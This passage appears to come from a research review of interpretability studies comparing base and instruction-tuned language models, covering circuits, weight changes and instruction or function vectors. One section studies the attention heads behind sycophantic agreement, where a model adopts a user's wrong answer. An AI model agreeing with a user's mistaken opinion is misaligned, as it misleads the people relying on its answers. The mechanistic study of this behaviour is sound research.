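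Pandere and colleagues avoided this error by using plain text for both versions. Their behavioural result also agrees with Gupta and colleagues' plain-text finding that tuning significantly reduced the influence of hints in four of six model pairs. It is still unknown how the three instruct models would treat a terse false statement inside a chat template.

### Stronger opinions, unchanged answers

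Reweighting need not affect a whole circuit equally. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, separated the heads that carry a user's opinion from those that retrieve an answer, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They used three versions of each multiple-choice question:

- In the plain version, the model correctly chooses option D, helium.
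- In the opinion version, the user believes the answer is B, hydrogen, and the model agrees.
- In the swapped version, there is no opinion, but helium now has the letter B and hydrogen has D. The model chooses B again, this time correctly.

The researchers took one head's output at the last token of the plain version and inserted it into each of the other two. They measured the effect as the share of the gap in logit difference that the insertion closed, where 0 means no effect and 1 means a full return to the plain result. Heads from the eighteenth layer onwards had an effect in both versions, so they probably retrieve whichever answer the model gives. A group of earlier heads had an effect only when the prompt contained an opinion for them to transmit.

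Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on the base model to see which of these heads existed before tuning. For both the base and instruct models, they replaced the opinion with a bare statement, "The answer is (B)", because "I" has no fixed referent for a base model.

| Measure | Early heads (opinion) | Late heads (answer) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared among the ten strongest | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation between base and instruct effects | 0.68 | 0.96 |
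| Change in instruct effect per unit of base effect | 1.33 | 1.01 |
| Average effect in the base model | 0.051 | 0.117 |
| Average effect in the instruct model | 0.116 | 0.118 |

The effect of the early heads more than doubled, while the late heads hardly changed. This is the most direct evidence that tuning can strengthen one part of a circuit and leave the next part alone. Both groups were already present in the base model, but seven shared heads out of ten is a Jaccard overlap of only 0.54, which would not count as "high" under the rule in *Rewired or Gated?*.

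The doubling is probably an overestimate. Chen and colleagues averaged the ten early heads that were strongest in the instruct model, and heads chosen for their strength in one model tend to look weaker in the other. The slope of 1.33 uses all the early heads and suggests a more modest increase. Only the instruct model received a chat template, which could also have contributed to the increase. The template did not strengthen every head equally, because that would have affected the late heads too, but it could have strengthened opinions in particular, and the results of Gupta and colleagues make this plausible.

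The comparison covers only opinions that name or assert an answer. When a user just asks "Are you sure?", Llama 3.1 8B Instruct relies on a substantially different set of early heads, with only four of the top ten in common. Several of these heads carry information about the model's original answer, apparently to suppress it. Chen and colleagues did not look for them in the base model. Challenges to a previous answer are much more common in conversations than in ordinary text, so the model's response to them would be a good place to look for a mechanism that tuning builds.

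### When a circuit fails in the other version

Lists of shared heads can hide a change in how the heads work together. Owusu and colleagues ran stricter transfer tests on anchoring circuits in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They adapted 100 numerical questions from OpAQ, a dataset on anchoring, into multiple-choice questions with nine answers each. They put a sentence about a slot machine with an irrelevant number before each question. If the true answer is 27 days, the number might be 15 or 49. The control prompt replaces the number with a string of X's.

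The table gives the faithfulness of circuits containing 5% of the edges, both in the model version where the researchers found them and in the other version. A value of 1 means the circuit fully reproduces the difference between the control and anchored prompts. Random circuits of the same size score about 0.

| Model and anchor | With its own circuit | With the other version's circuit |
|---|---|---|
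| Qwen base, low | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| Qwen instruct, low | 0.89 | 1.86 |
| Llama base, low | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Llama instruct, low | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Qwen base, high | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Qwen instruct, high | 1.07 | 0.88 |
| Llama base, high | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Llama instruct, high | 0.86 | 0.57 |

For high anchors, three of the four exchanges work well. For low anchors, none does. The score of 1.86 is also a failure, because the base model's circuit exaggerates the difference in the instruct model by 86%. If tuning had only changed the strength of a fixed circuit, one would expect these exchanges to work better.

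This is the best evidence for rewiring in the studies of instruct models described here, but it is limited. Llama's own circuits for low anchors are not faithful enough to serve as a standard, so their failure in the other version is hard to interpret. That leaves the two Qwen results, and even there the instruct model uses many of the edges that the base model needs. When Owusu and colleagues ran the instruct model's circuit for high anchors in the base model on low anchors, it reached 0.78, compared with 0.29 for the instruct model's circuit for low anchors. The search on low-anchor prompts had not ranked those edges highly enough to include them.

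Larger circuits transfer much better. Averaged over all sizes, circuits from the other version scored 0.90 to 0.99, close to the 0.92 to 0.97 of the model's own circuits. Large circuits dominate this average, however, and even random circuits score at least 0.25. Owusu and colleagues conclude that tuning preserves the broader pathway but changes which edges matter most within it, which goes beyond strengthening or weakening the whole circuit but falls short of building a new one.

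Tuning also changed how strongly anchors affected the models. In Qwen, a high anchor lowered the correct answer's logit relative to the anchor's by 2.29 in the base model and 7.10 in the instruct model. The shift in the average answer grew proportionally less, from 13% to 20% of the range of options, so much of the increase in the logit effect had little effect on the answers.

### Heads that appear after training

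*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) argues more directly that training builds new circuits, but it studies reasoning training, which usually comes after instruction tuning and teaches a model to work through hard problems in many steps. The study identifies a circuit of attention heads before and after this training, and calls the heads that are active only in the later circuit "emergent". It then sets the outputs of these heads to zero in the trained model and measures its scores on benchmarks such as AIME, a mathematics competition. A drop in the score is evidence that the trained model depends on these heads.

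Dependence on certain heads after training does not show that they were inactive before. A head can be missing from the circuit found before training because it fell just below the cut-off. In the study of objects in boxes, for example, the larger circuit found after tuning also improved the base model's accuracy, so the additional heads were probably already useful for the task before tuning. *Thinking Sparks!* describes the change as strengthening specific heads, which is closer to reweighting than the word "emergent" suggests. A better test of whether the heads are new would be to insert their outputs from the trained model into the earlier model and check whether its later layers can use them.

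Instruction tuning may still build new circuits. The studies that favour reweighting chose behaviours that base models already have, such as following false statements, adopting opinions and drifting towards irrelevant numbers, because researchers can compare circuits only when the effect is measurable in both the base and tuned models. Choosing such behaviours makes reweighting the likely result. A fairer test would use behaviours that base models rarely or never show, such as writing an end marker after a complete answer or refusing a harmful request.

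### Can tools move from the base model to the instruct model?

Pandere and colleagues conclude from their results that methods for interpreting or steering a base model "should transfer directly" to its instruct version. They found important heads in both versions, but they report no test of whether a tool calibrated on the base model can control the instruct model.

Gupta and Gupta (2026) tested part of the claim in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*. They used several methods to train a model to rely more on evidence in the prompt, starting from the same checkpoint each time. Before training, they found a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to relying on the prompt. Subtracting this direction after training suppressed the gains from both supervised training and preference tuning. Adding it to the starting checkpoint was less effective, recovering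 35% of the gain from preference tuning at the strength they considered free of serious side effects. The trained models also used largely the same heads as the starting checkpoint.

When researchers ablate one component, others may compensate, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) compares this compensation in base and instruct versions of Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. The same components compensate in both versions, but in Qwen and Mistral the compensation is stronger after tuning. Some components that had only a weak effect on the base model's answer also push against the instruct model's answer. An ablation that works in a base model could therefore have a different effect in the instruct model, even when it targets the right component.

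The anchoring results are a reason for more caution with small circuits. After tuning, a tool that relies on 5% of Qwen's edges could work for high anchors and fail for low ones. For now, researchers can reasonably search for important heads in a base model, but they need to remeasure the strength of any intervention in the instruct model, with its chat template in place.

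## Which layers, attention heads and feed-forward weights change?

Instruction tuning changes the weights in every layer that researchers have measured, usually by a small amount, but which of these changes matter is less clear. *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reports that attention heads in the lower and middle layers encode more relations with instruction verbs such as "write" and "classify" after tuning. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) finds that a base model and its instruct version differ mainly in the late layers.

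The two findings are compatible because Wu and colleagues looked for these relations in the weights, while Wolfram and Schein compared activations. A changed weight in an early layer may have little visible effect until a later layer responds to it.

### How much the response depends on the instruction

Wu and colleagues compared LLaMA-7B with its tuned version Vicuna-7B, and the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral with its instruct version. They began by estimating how much each token of the prompt contributes to each token of the response. If $Z$ is all the text before the response token $y$, the importance of a prompt token $x$ is

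$$I(x, y) = P(y \mid Z) - P(y \mid Z \text{ without } x)$$

They approximated this difference with a gradient. For each response token, they rescaled the scores so that the most important prompt token had a score of 10, and set scores of 7 or below to zero. If $S_1, \dots, S_M$ are one prompt token's scores for the $M$ response tokens, its *importance density* is

$$a = \frac{\sum_m S_m}{\left(\sum_m S_m^4\right)^{1/4}}$$

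A token that influences one response token has a density of 1, and a token that influences 16 response tokens equally has a density of 8. The measure is therefore high for words that influence the response throughout.

The instruction words in LIMA's test prompts had an average density, after a further normalisation, of 1.56 in Vicuna and 1.27 in LLaMA. The gap was smaller on two other sets of prompts. Wu and colleagues conclude that tuning helps a model recognise the instruction and keep using it.

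The difference may partly result from Vicuna's better answers rather than cause them, because the researchers scored each model on its own response. In one example, both models begin by repeating an email from the prompt, but only Vicuna goes on to analyse its tone as requested. Copied text depends mostly on the passage being copied. Within Vicuna, the density on LIMA was 1.62 when the response followed the instruction and 1.28 when it didn't, which is close to LLaMA's average. Scoring both models on the same response would be a fairer comparison.

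### Verbs in attention heads, concepts in feed-forward layers

Wu and colleagues used only the weights to interpret the attention heads. Two matrices determine how strongly a head attends from one word to another. The researchers listed the words that most activate each dimension of these matrices and kept pairs of words that tend to occur together. They then described each head by its most frequent pairs.

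They next took 45 instruction verbs and 3,000 common verbs, and checked which heads had gained or lost word pairs containing each verb. The table gives the average share of these heads that gained pairs. A value of 50% means that as many heads gained pairs as lost them.

| Layers | LLaMA, instruction verbs | LLaMA, common verbs | Mistral, instruction verbs | Mistral, common verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
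| 1–8 | 66.0% | 49.6% | 68.9% | 52.7% |
| 9–16 | 62.3% | 50.7% | 55.6% | 51.8% |
| 17–24 | 52.2% | 50.9% | 66.9% | 53.0% |
| 25–32 | 43.5% | 48.7% | 57.0% | 52.1% |

The evidence for the middle layers is weak, since only the differences in the first eight layers are statistically significant (p = 0.005 for LLaMA and 0.011 for Mistral). The Mistral difference would not be significant after a standard correction for eight comparisons.

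Wu and colleagues found that the complete lists of word pairs in LLaMA and Vicuna differed more in deeper layers. Even within this one study, which layers appear to change most depends on whether one counts all word relations or only those with instruction verbs. The descriptions of late heads are also less reliable, because they are based on the words' input embeddings, while a late head reads a residual stream that many layers have already altered.

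For each feed-forward layer, the researchers found the 300 directions along which its output weights vary most and listed the 15 words closest to each direction. ChatGPT then described the concept each list of words shared and the tasks it could be useful for. From LLaMA to Vicuna, the share of concepts useful for writing rose from 51.5% to 53.5%, and the share useful for coding rose from 28.6% to 29.5%. The share useful for translation fell from 26.3% to 25.3%, and the change for mathematics was not significant. The balance between concepts about meaning, grammar, word structure and sound hardly changed.

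Wu and colleagues describe this as rotating existing knowledge towards users' tasks. But the shifts are only one or two percentage points, and they depend on ChatGPT's classification of what each concept is useful for. The percentages also combine all layers, so they do not show which layers' feed-forward weights changed.

### Why the late layers look different

Wolfram and Schein compared the texts that produce similar activations at each layer. They ran a set of texts through a model and recorded the residual stream after every layer, at the last token of each text. For each text and layer, they then found the ten other texts with the most similar activations. If layer $i$ of one model and layer $j$ of another agree on seven of the ten neighbours, their score for that text is 0.7. The average over all the texts in the set $D$ is

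$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{10\,|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \left| N_i(x) \cap N'_j(x) \right|$$

where $N_i(x)$ and $N'_j(x)$ are the two sets of neighbours. An *affinity matrix* contains this score for every pair of layers. High values along its diagonal mean that layers at the same depth group the texts in similar ways. With 2,048 texts, the score expected by chance is only about 0.005.

They applied this method to the base and instruct versions of Gemma 2 9B, which is well above the size limit for a small model. On web text, corresponding layers of the two versions were highly similar at every depth. On IFEval, a set of prompts that tests whether models follow instructions, the similarity was much lower in the later layers.

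Wolfram and Schein suggest that late layers may perform the functions that instruction tuning targets, while early layers do work that every language model needs, such as parsing the input. Alternatively, Google may have trained only the late layers.

Measuring at the last token probably contributes to the pattern. At the end of an instruction, a base model often predicts more of the user's text, while an instruct model predicts the beginning of an answer. The layers nearest the output have to represent this difference. By contrast, at the end of a news article, both models predict more of the article. The measure also misses some changes. If tuning doubled every activation in a layer, for example, the measure would show no change, because each text would keep the same neighbours.

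### Three meanings of "change"

To compare these findings, one has to separate three quantities:

- how far a component's weights move
- how far its activations move on a given input
- how much its causal effect on the answer moves, as measured by patching or ablation

Tuning can change a component's output without changing that component's weights. In a small invented model, an early component writes a signal $s = w x$ to the residual stream, where $x$ is 1 for an instruction and 0 for ordinary text. A late component outputs the logit for starting an answer, which is $20(s - 1)$ if $s$ is above 1 and zero otherwise. Tuning raises $w$ from 1.0 to 1.1 and leaves the late component's weights alone, yet the late component's output for an instruction rises from 0 to 2.

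| Quantity | Early component | Late component |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.0 → 1.1 | 20 → 20 |
| Output on ordinary text | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Output on an instruction | 1.0 → 1.1 | 0 → 2 |
| Fall in the logit after ablation, on an instruction | 0 → 2 | 0 → 2 |

The weights change only in the early component, but the activations change most in the late component, and only when the input is an instruction, as in Gemma 2 9B. Ablation shows that the tuned model depends on both components.

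Real models show signs of the same process. When Gupta and colleagues copied tuned feed-forward weights into the first two layers of Llama 3.1 8B, existing attention heads in later layers made the model follow hints more often. Changes in late weights also matter, since Zhou's tuned late layers had some effect even when placed after the base model's early layers.

### How far the weights move

Zhaohui Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, measured the weights of eight base and instruct pairs, five of them small. For each weight matrix, the relative distance between the two versions is

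$$\epsilon = \frac{\lVert W_{\text{base}} - W_{\text{tuned}} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{\text{base}} \rVert_F}$$

The norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If two weights change from (3, 4) to (3.4, 3.7), the change has a norm of 0.5 and the original weights have a norm of 5, so $\epsilon$ is 0.1. The table gives averages over the matrices in each layer.

| Model | Average distance | Range across layers |
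|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.011 | 0.01–0.02 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.045 | 0.04–0.05 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.049 | 0.04–0.08 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.110 | 0.10–0.12 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.156 | 0.12–0.17 |

The average distance varies 14-fold between models, but by at most a factor of about two between the layers of any one model. In Gemma 2 2B, even the layer that changed least moved by about 4%. If Google tuned the 9-billion-parameter version similarly, it trained more than just the late layers, which makes Wolfram and Schein's alternative explanation unlikely.

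Zhaohui Wang also reports that the cosine similarity between the two versions' weights is at least 0.99 on average in every layer. Weights can move by 10% and still have a cosine similarity of 0.995, as in the example above. Further pre-training moves weights much more than instruction tuning does. Versions of Qwen 2.5 that Alibaba trained further on code or mathematics have a cosine similarity to their base models of only about 0.5 to 0.75.

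The high similarity shows that heads and neurons keep their places during tuning, as circuit comparisons assume. The neurons in a feed-forward layer could swap places without changing the layer's output, as long as their input and output weights moved together. When Wang shuffled the neurons in one layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B this way, the similarity fell from about 1.000 to 0.002. Researchers can therefore reasonably match the heads of a base model and its instruct version by number.

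How far a model's weights moved is a poor guide to how much its behaviour or circuits changed. Llama 3.2 3B's weights moved ten times as far as Qwen 2.5 3B's, yet in tests by Pandere and colleagues, tuning changed the two models' responses to terse false statements by about the same amount, and Qwen kept fewer of its top 50 edges than Llama did. Two models are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that behaviour can change about as much even when the weights move far less.

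Averages per layer also hide differences between attention and feed-forward weights. The only detailed breakdown is for a middle layer of the larger Qwen 2.5 7B, where neither type stands out and every matrix has a cosine similarity of at least 0.9997 before and after tuning.

### From changed weights to changed effects

Wang also tested whether the base model's layers still work inside the tuned model by gradually replacing one tuned layer at a time with its base version and measuring the loss on Wikipedia text. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, no replacement raised the loss by more than 0.007. In Llama 3.2 1B, the middle layers were also interchangeable, but replacing the first layer raised the loss by about 0.15, and replacing the last raised it by 2.76, which means the probability of the correct token fell by a factor of about 16 on average.

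The last layer of Llama 3.2 1B does not necessarily hold the ability to follow instructions. Replacing all 16 layers raised the loss by 2.68, almost as much as replacing the last layer alone, although the complete base model presumably predicts Wikipedia text well. The base layers probably fit badly with the tuned weights that Wang left in place outside them, such as the matrix that produces the logits. Wikipedia text is also a poor test of following instructions, because a base layer could keep the loss on it low and still make the model worse at answering a request.

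*Weight Patching* tests the effect of changed weights on instructions directly. The method copies the tuned weights of one head or one feed-forward neuron into the base model and runs it on a prompt with an instruction. The researchers first find a direction in the tuned model's residual stream that separates prompts with an instruction from the same prompts without it. If $F$ measures how closely a model's activations match this direction, the score of a component is

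$$E = \frac{F(\text{base with tuned component}) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{tuned}) - F(\text{base})}$$

Each component's score is the share of the gap between the two models that copying its weights closes, as in cross-model activation patching. The high-scoring components were in shallow layers. Patching activations instead of weights pointed to heads in the middle layers, which appear to combine the earlier signals, and to later components that turn the result into a response.

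This result fits the idea that early weight changes produce late activation changes, but the method partly guarantees it. The researchers measure the direction at one chosen layer, and weights after that layer cannot affect the measurement, so those weights would score zero even if they contributed to instruction following.

Weight changes and activation changes also overlap little at the level of channels, the individual dimensions of a layer. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) compares maths and coding versions of Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 7B with other versions of the same models, taking the 1% of channels whose weights changed most and the 1% whose activations changed most. The two sets shared 20% to 25% of their channels in a few languages, but close to single digits in others. Two random sets would share about 1%, so the changes are related, but a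 list of the most altered weights would miss most of the channels whose activations changed most. The maths and coding versions have had much more training than an ordinary instruct model, so the overlap could differ after instruction tuning alone.

### Predicting the changes before training

Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, try to predict which components will matter after fine-tuning without completing the training. They start with a brief trial run: one pass through 1% of the training data, at 1% of the normal learning rate. This moves the weights $\theta$ by a small amount $\Delta\theta$. If $E(\theta)$ is a component's estimated patching effect and $S(\theta)$ is the rate at which this effect changes with the weights, the prediction is

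$$E_{\text{tuned}} \approx E(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[S(\theta) + S(\theta + K\Delta\theta)\right] \cdot K\Delta\theta$$

The number $K$ scales the trial step up to the length of a full training run. Suppose a component has an effect of 0.2, which grows by 0.01 per trial step at the start and 0.03 at the end, an average of 0.02. If full training is 20 times as long as the trial step, the predicted effect is 0.2 + 20 × 0.02, or 0.6. The true length is unknown, so the researchers average the predictions for ten values of $K$.

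They tested the predictions by training only the highest-ranked 20% of the weights in Mistral 7B. The table shows the resulting accuracy on arithmetic.

| How the researchers chose the weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 43.8% |
| Importance in the original model | 55.8% |
| Importance after the trial run | 87.2% |
| Predicted importance after full training | 98.8% |

Choosing weights by their importance in the original model was only modestly better than choosing them at random, and most of the gain came from the trial run, before any extrapolation. However, training all the weights reached only 15.7% accuracy, far below training a random fifth of them. The training settings may have suited the runs that trained only some of the weights better, so these accuracies are uncertain evidence that the method identified the right weights.

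In a more direct test using the "Mary and John" task, Chen, Zhu and Wang compared the 50 components they predicted to be most important with the top 50 in a fully tuned Mistral 7B. Trial runs on 1% of the data gave a closer match than runs on 10%, apparently because a larger trial step leaves less room to extrapolate. Runs on only one or two examples gave erratic predictions; a sample that small can move the weights in the wrong direction.

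Researchers have not yet applied the method to instruction tuning or small models. Chen, Zhu and Wang used models of 7 to 30 billion parameters and tasks with very short answers, and they describe instruction tuning's long responses as an unsolved problem. A first test on a small model would take little compute, since one per cent of Dolly is about 150 records. Researchers could check predictions from Pythia 2.8B against dolly-v2-3b. They would need to measure a behaviour that shows in a single token, such as whether the model begins an answer or continues the user's question.

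## How does a tuned model recognise an instruction and choose the task?

A model can only answer the prompt "Given an adjective, state its antonym. hot" with "cold" if information about the task travels from the instruction to the last token. Researchers have found activations along this route that summarise the task. Inserting them into a prompt with no instruction makes the model more likely to do the task. Base models form these summaries too, so instruction tuning might improve the summaries or change how later layers respond to them.

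### Function vectors

The idea comes from research on prompts that contain examples instead of instructions. A base model can often continue "Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago, Egypt:" with "Cairo", although nothing in the prompt names the task. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd et al., 2024) traced this ability to a small set of attention heads. The sum of these heads' typical outputs is called the *function vector*, and adding it to the model's activations can make the model perform the task in a different context.

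Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, describe the procedure:

1. Run the model on many prompts with correct examples of one task, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that Japan might come with Santiago. The model now usually fails.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt again, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1. The head's score is the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer.
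4. Pick the heads with the highest scores across many tasks, and add up their averages for the task of interest.

If $\tilde{p}$ is a shuffled prompt, $y$ the correct answer, $\bar{a}_h$ the average output of head $h$ and $A$ the set of chosen heads, the score and the function vector are

$$\text{score}(h) = P(y \mid \tilde{p},\ a_h := \bar{a}_h) - P(y \mid \tilde{p}), \qquad v = \sum_{h \in A} \bar{a}_h$$

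For example, if "Cairo" has a probability of 0.05 on the shuffled prompt and 0.12 after the replacement, the head scores 0.07. To test the finished vector, researchers add it to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model, on a prompt containing only the question "Egypt".

### Vectors from instructions

Davidson and colleagues extended the method to instructions such as "Map country names to their capitals". An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so for step 2 they replaced it with text of similar length and probability: random tokens, a passage from Wikipedia, or an instruction for another task. They used 50 simple tasks and kept the five instructions per task that worked best for each model.

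The resulting vectors raised accuracy on prompts without an instruction from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. They worked much better in instruct models than in base models, and the gain was smaller in Llama 3.2 1B than in larger models.

Examples and instructions mostly involve different attention heads. In both the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B, the 20 highest-scoring heads for examples and the 20 for instructions had only seven in common, although two random sets of 20 from the model's 672 heads would share fewer than one on average.

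Tuning changed where the instruction heads are. In the base models, the heads used only for instructions are on average several layers deeper than the heads for examples, but in the instruct models the two groups are at almost the same depth. Davidson and colleagues suggest that tuning induces an alternative mechanism for working out the task, which would be closer to rewiring than most of the changes seen in other behaviours. But the shift could also be reweighting, because the effect of instructions is spread over many heads. In Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, the top 20 heads for examples had an average score 3.6 times that of the top 20 for instructions, so a slight strengthening of some early heads could move them into the top 20 for instructions.

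The models' accuracy with ordinary prompts shows how much of the ability exists before tuning. The table gives averages over the 50 tasks.

| Model | With ten examples | With an instruction | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, base | 66% | 55% | 18% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instruct | 69% | 66% | 16% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 75% | 71% | 15% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruct | 79% | 83% | 11% |
| OLMo 2 7B, base | 73% | 82% | 17% |
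| OLMo 2 7B, after instruction tuning | 77% | 84% | 15% |

Tuning improved the two small models' accuracy by 11 and 12 percentage points with instructions, but by only about 4 with examples. However, the base version of Llama 3.2 1B already does three times as well with an instruction as without one. This suggests that a base model can often choose the right task from an instruction, at least when the task is simple and the researchers have selected wordings that work.

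In OLMo 2, instruction tuning raised accuracy by less than two points, but it made the vectors that summarise the task noticeably more effective, and preference tuning improved them further. Tuning may therefore concentrate information about the task in a few attention heads, even when the base model could already use that information in a more scattered form.

### Instruction vectors in OLMo 2

A function vector comes from the last token of the whole prompt, after the model has combined the task with the question. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues, 2026) instead examines the activation at the last token of the instruction, which it calls an *instruction vector*. The question comes later in the prompt, so this activation can only summarise the instruction.

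The study used OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. For each size, the developers released the base model, a checkpoint from after instruction tuning and another from after preference tuning. The main tasks come in pairs that use the same input words. Given an adjective, the model produces either its comparative or its antonym. Given an animal, it produces either a typical colour or a yes or no answer about whether the animal can fly.

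The researchers ran the model on an instruction and a question and stored the residual stream activations at the full stop that ends the instruction. They then replaced the whole instruction with one filler token and inserted the stored activations at that token's position in one or two layers. They measured the effect with the *reciprocal rank* of the correct answer, which is 1 divided by its place in the model's list of likely next tokens. If the answer moves from tenth to second place, its reciprocal rank rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

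The table shows the largest average rise for each 1-billion-parameter checkpoint, with the layers in brackets. The 16 layers are numbered 0 to 15. Where several choices tied, the table gives one with the fewest layers.

| Task | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.16 (1 and 14) | 0.14 (3) | 0.13 (3 and 14) |
| Comparative | 0.08 (1) | 0.08 (0) | 0.07 (0) |
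| Colour | 0.15 (6 and 13) | 0.11 (3 and 13) | 0.12 (0 and 13) |
| Can it fly? | 0.17 (4 and 8) | 0.05 (3 and 7) | 0.04 (3 and 7) |

The best choice of layers always includes one in the first half of the model, so the summary forms early. The best layers are mostly the same in the two tuned checkpoints but different in the base model. The effects are modest. An average rise of 0.14 could mean that the answer went from far down the list to first place on one prompt in seven. On four harder tasks from the BIG-bench benchmark, such as spotting sarcasm, no choice of one or two layers raised the average for the tuned 1-billion-parameter checkpoints by more than 0.01. The evidence for a compact summary is therefore mostly limited to one-word answers to very simple instructions.

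Bigoulaeva and colleagues also used a language model to help write 200 paraphrases of each instruction, and trained a linear probe to identify the task from the activation. The probe was more than 98% accurate in both base and tuned checkpoints, which shows that the tasks are distinguishable even without tuning. But paraphrases of one instruction tend to share words such as "fly" or "colour", and a probe could be accurate by detecting those words even if the activation contained no information about what to do with them.

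### Are the vectors non-linear?

A simple classifier can separate the tasks, so in this sense the summaries are linear. Bigoulaeva and colleagues argue that their *effects* are not. If $f$ is the rise in reciprocal rank and $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the activations from two layers, they claim that

$$f(x_i \text{ and } x_j) \ge f(x_i) + f(x_j)$$

They call this property superadditivity. Most methods in circuit research patch one component at a time, which can miss a component that only has an effect together with another.

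Inserting activations at some pairs of layers has more effect than inserting them at either layer alone. In the base model, inserting the activations from layers 4 and 8 together raised the reciprocal rank by 0.17 on the flying task, while neither layer alone raised it by more than about 0.05. One likely reason is that attention heads at later tokens read from the instruction's position in many layers. If only layer 8 has the right activation, heads in earlier layers still read the filler token.

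Other pairs of layers have a smaller effect together than the sum of their separate effects. On the colour task, layers 6 and 7 of the base model raised the reciprocal rank by 0.11 and 0.10 separately, but by only 0.14 together. Pairs that include layer 15 are uninformative because it is the last layer, so no later layer can use the inserted activation.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues report that the inequality holds to a significant degree for all models and tasks, but their statistical test appears to contain an error. They scored each of 100 prompts 1 if the inequality held and 0 if it did not. The published t-values match a test that compares the mean score with 50, when the natural reference would be 0.5. Any mixture of ones and zeros would look highly significant in such a test. If the inequality held for half the prompts, for example, the mean would be 0.5 and its standard error 0.0503,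 giving a t-value of (0.5 − 50) / 0.0503, or about −985, which is the published value closest to zero.

The t-values can also be converted back into the share of prompts for which the inequality held. The paper highlights layers 3 and 7 on the flying task, but for that pair the inequality held on only 39% of prompts in the instruction-tuned 1-billion-parameter checkpoint. The averages show that some layers strengthen each other's effects, but not that instruction vectors are superadditive in general.

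### Does tuning let the summary select a circuit?

Bigoulaeva and colleagues' main claim about tuning is that base and tuned models build similar task summaries, but that these summaries can select the circuit that answers the question only after tuning. Wu and colleagues found that attention heads in early layers encode verbs more strongly after tuning. Those verbs could help to build the summary, but selecting a circuit would happen later.

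To test the claim, the researchers traced paths through the 1-billion-parameter checkpoints without patching anything. On any one prompt, each non-linear step can be treated as a fixed multiplication. For instance, a unit that turns negative inputs into zero multiplies an input of 3 by 1 and an input of −2 by 0. With the multipliers fixed, the model's output is a sum of separate paths from the input tokens. There are too many paths to list, so the researchers followed each head only to the token it attended to most, and in further runs to the top two or three. They kept the paths that would on their own put the correct answer among the 100 most likely tokens, then recorded which heads those paths used.

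In most tasks, more of these paths started at the end of the instruction than at any other token examined. The flying task was an exception. Its instruction has two sentences, the second of which asks for "yes" or "no", and most of the paths started at the full stop after the first sentence. This suggests that the model forms a summary as soon as it has read a complete request.

If a summary selects the circuit, the antonym and comparative tasks should use similar heads in early layers and different heads in later layers. If tuning introduces this selection, the difference in later layers should be larger in the tuned checkpoints. The table gives the Jaccard overlap between the heads used for the two tasks, on paths that start at the end of the instruction.

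| Checkpoint | Tokens followed per head | Layers 0–2 | Layers 6–9 | Layers 10–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Instruction-tuned | 1 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Preference-tuned | 1 | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Base | 2 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Instruction-tuned | 2 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Preference-tuned | 2 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

Layers 6 to 9 fit the claim, since the two tasks share fewer heads there after tuning. In layers 10 to 15, the result depends on how many tokens are followed per head. With two tokens, the base model's heads differ more between the tasks than the tuned models' heads do. The lists of active heads are also unstable. In layers 4 and 5, the list produced by following two tokens had an overlap of only 0.18 to 0.27 with the list produced by following one.

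The base model's behaviour is harder to reconcile with the claim. Inserting instruction vectors raised the correct answer at least as much in the base model as in the tuned checkpoints on all four main tasks. The tuned models may have had less room to improve, but the base model's later layers clearly responded to its own instruction vectors. In Davidson and colleagues' tests, base models also did far better with an instruction than without one, so they must have some way of choosing between tasks. The evidence better fits the weaker claim that tuning makes an existing ability to choose between tasks more reliable, perhaps through the middle layers.

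An experiment with the adjective tasks could refute the stronger claim. Researchers could give the base model the instruction for the comparative and the word "hot", but replace its summary with one from the antonym instruction. If the answer changes from "hotter" to "cold" as often as it does in the tuned model, base summaries already select the task. Researchers could then insert the base model's summary into the tuned model to help locate what tuning changed. If the tuned model performs the task as well with this summary as it does with its own, the important changes are in the layers that read the summary.

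### Can researchers move the summary between models?

In a related test, Davidson and colleagues took the function vectors that instructions produce in instruct models and added them to the corresponding base models, using prompts with no instruction. In three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, accuracy rose nearly to the level the same vectors achieved in the instruct versions. The later layers of these base models could therefore already turn a good summary of the task into the right answer, which suggests that tuning mainly improved how the model forms that summary from the instruction.

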